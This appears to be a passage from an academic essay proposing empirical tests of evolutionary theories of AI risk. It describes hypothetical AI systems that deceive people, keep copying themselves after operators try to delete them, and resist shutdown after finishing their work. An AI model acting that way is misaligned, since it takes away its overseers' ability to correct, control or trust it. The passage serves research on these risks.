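Researchers could run the same hidden tests on successive releases to see whether deception gradually increases. Developers would have to keep these tests out of training and out of their decisions about what to release, since otherwise they would be selecting models that pass the tests. A rising rate of deception among models of similar capability would support Hendrycks, while a falling rate would support Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication.

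If companies whose AI systems harm outsiders keep growing after paying their fines, competition is selecting for the behaviour Hendrycks fears, but if they lose customers or regulators shut them down, AI is following the path of aviation. AI systems that kept copying themselves after their operators tried to delete them, with later copies harder to remove than earlier ones, would be evidence of the feral selection that both sides consider dangerous.

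If Heylighen is right, agents that have finished their work should accept shutdown, since no user needs them to continue. If many of these agents resisted and their instructions said nothing about survival, usefulness alone would not explain it. To test Harris's suggestion, researchers would need to develop two lineages from the same model. They would choose each new version by human ratings in one lineage and by automatic scores in the other, then compare how often the resulting models deceived people.

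To apply Lo and Zhao's condition, researchers would have to estimate *r* from what operators do after failures and withdrawals. They could record which systems operators restored and whether those systems had benefited people. If operators restored the systems that earned the most money, whether or not they had helped anyone, *r* would be close to zero and the model would predict no alignment, no matter how much the systems still depended on people.
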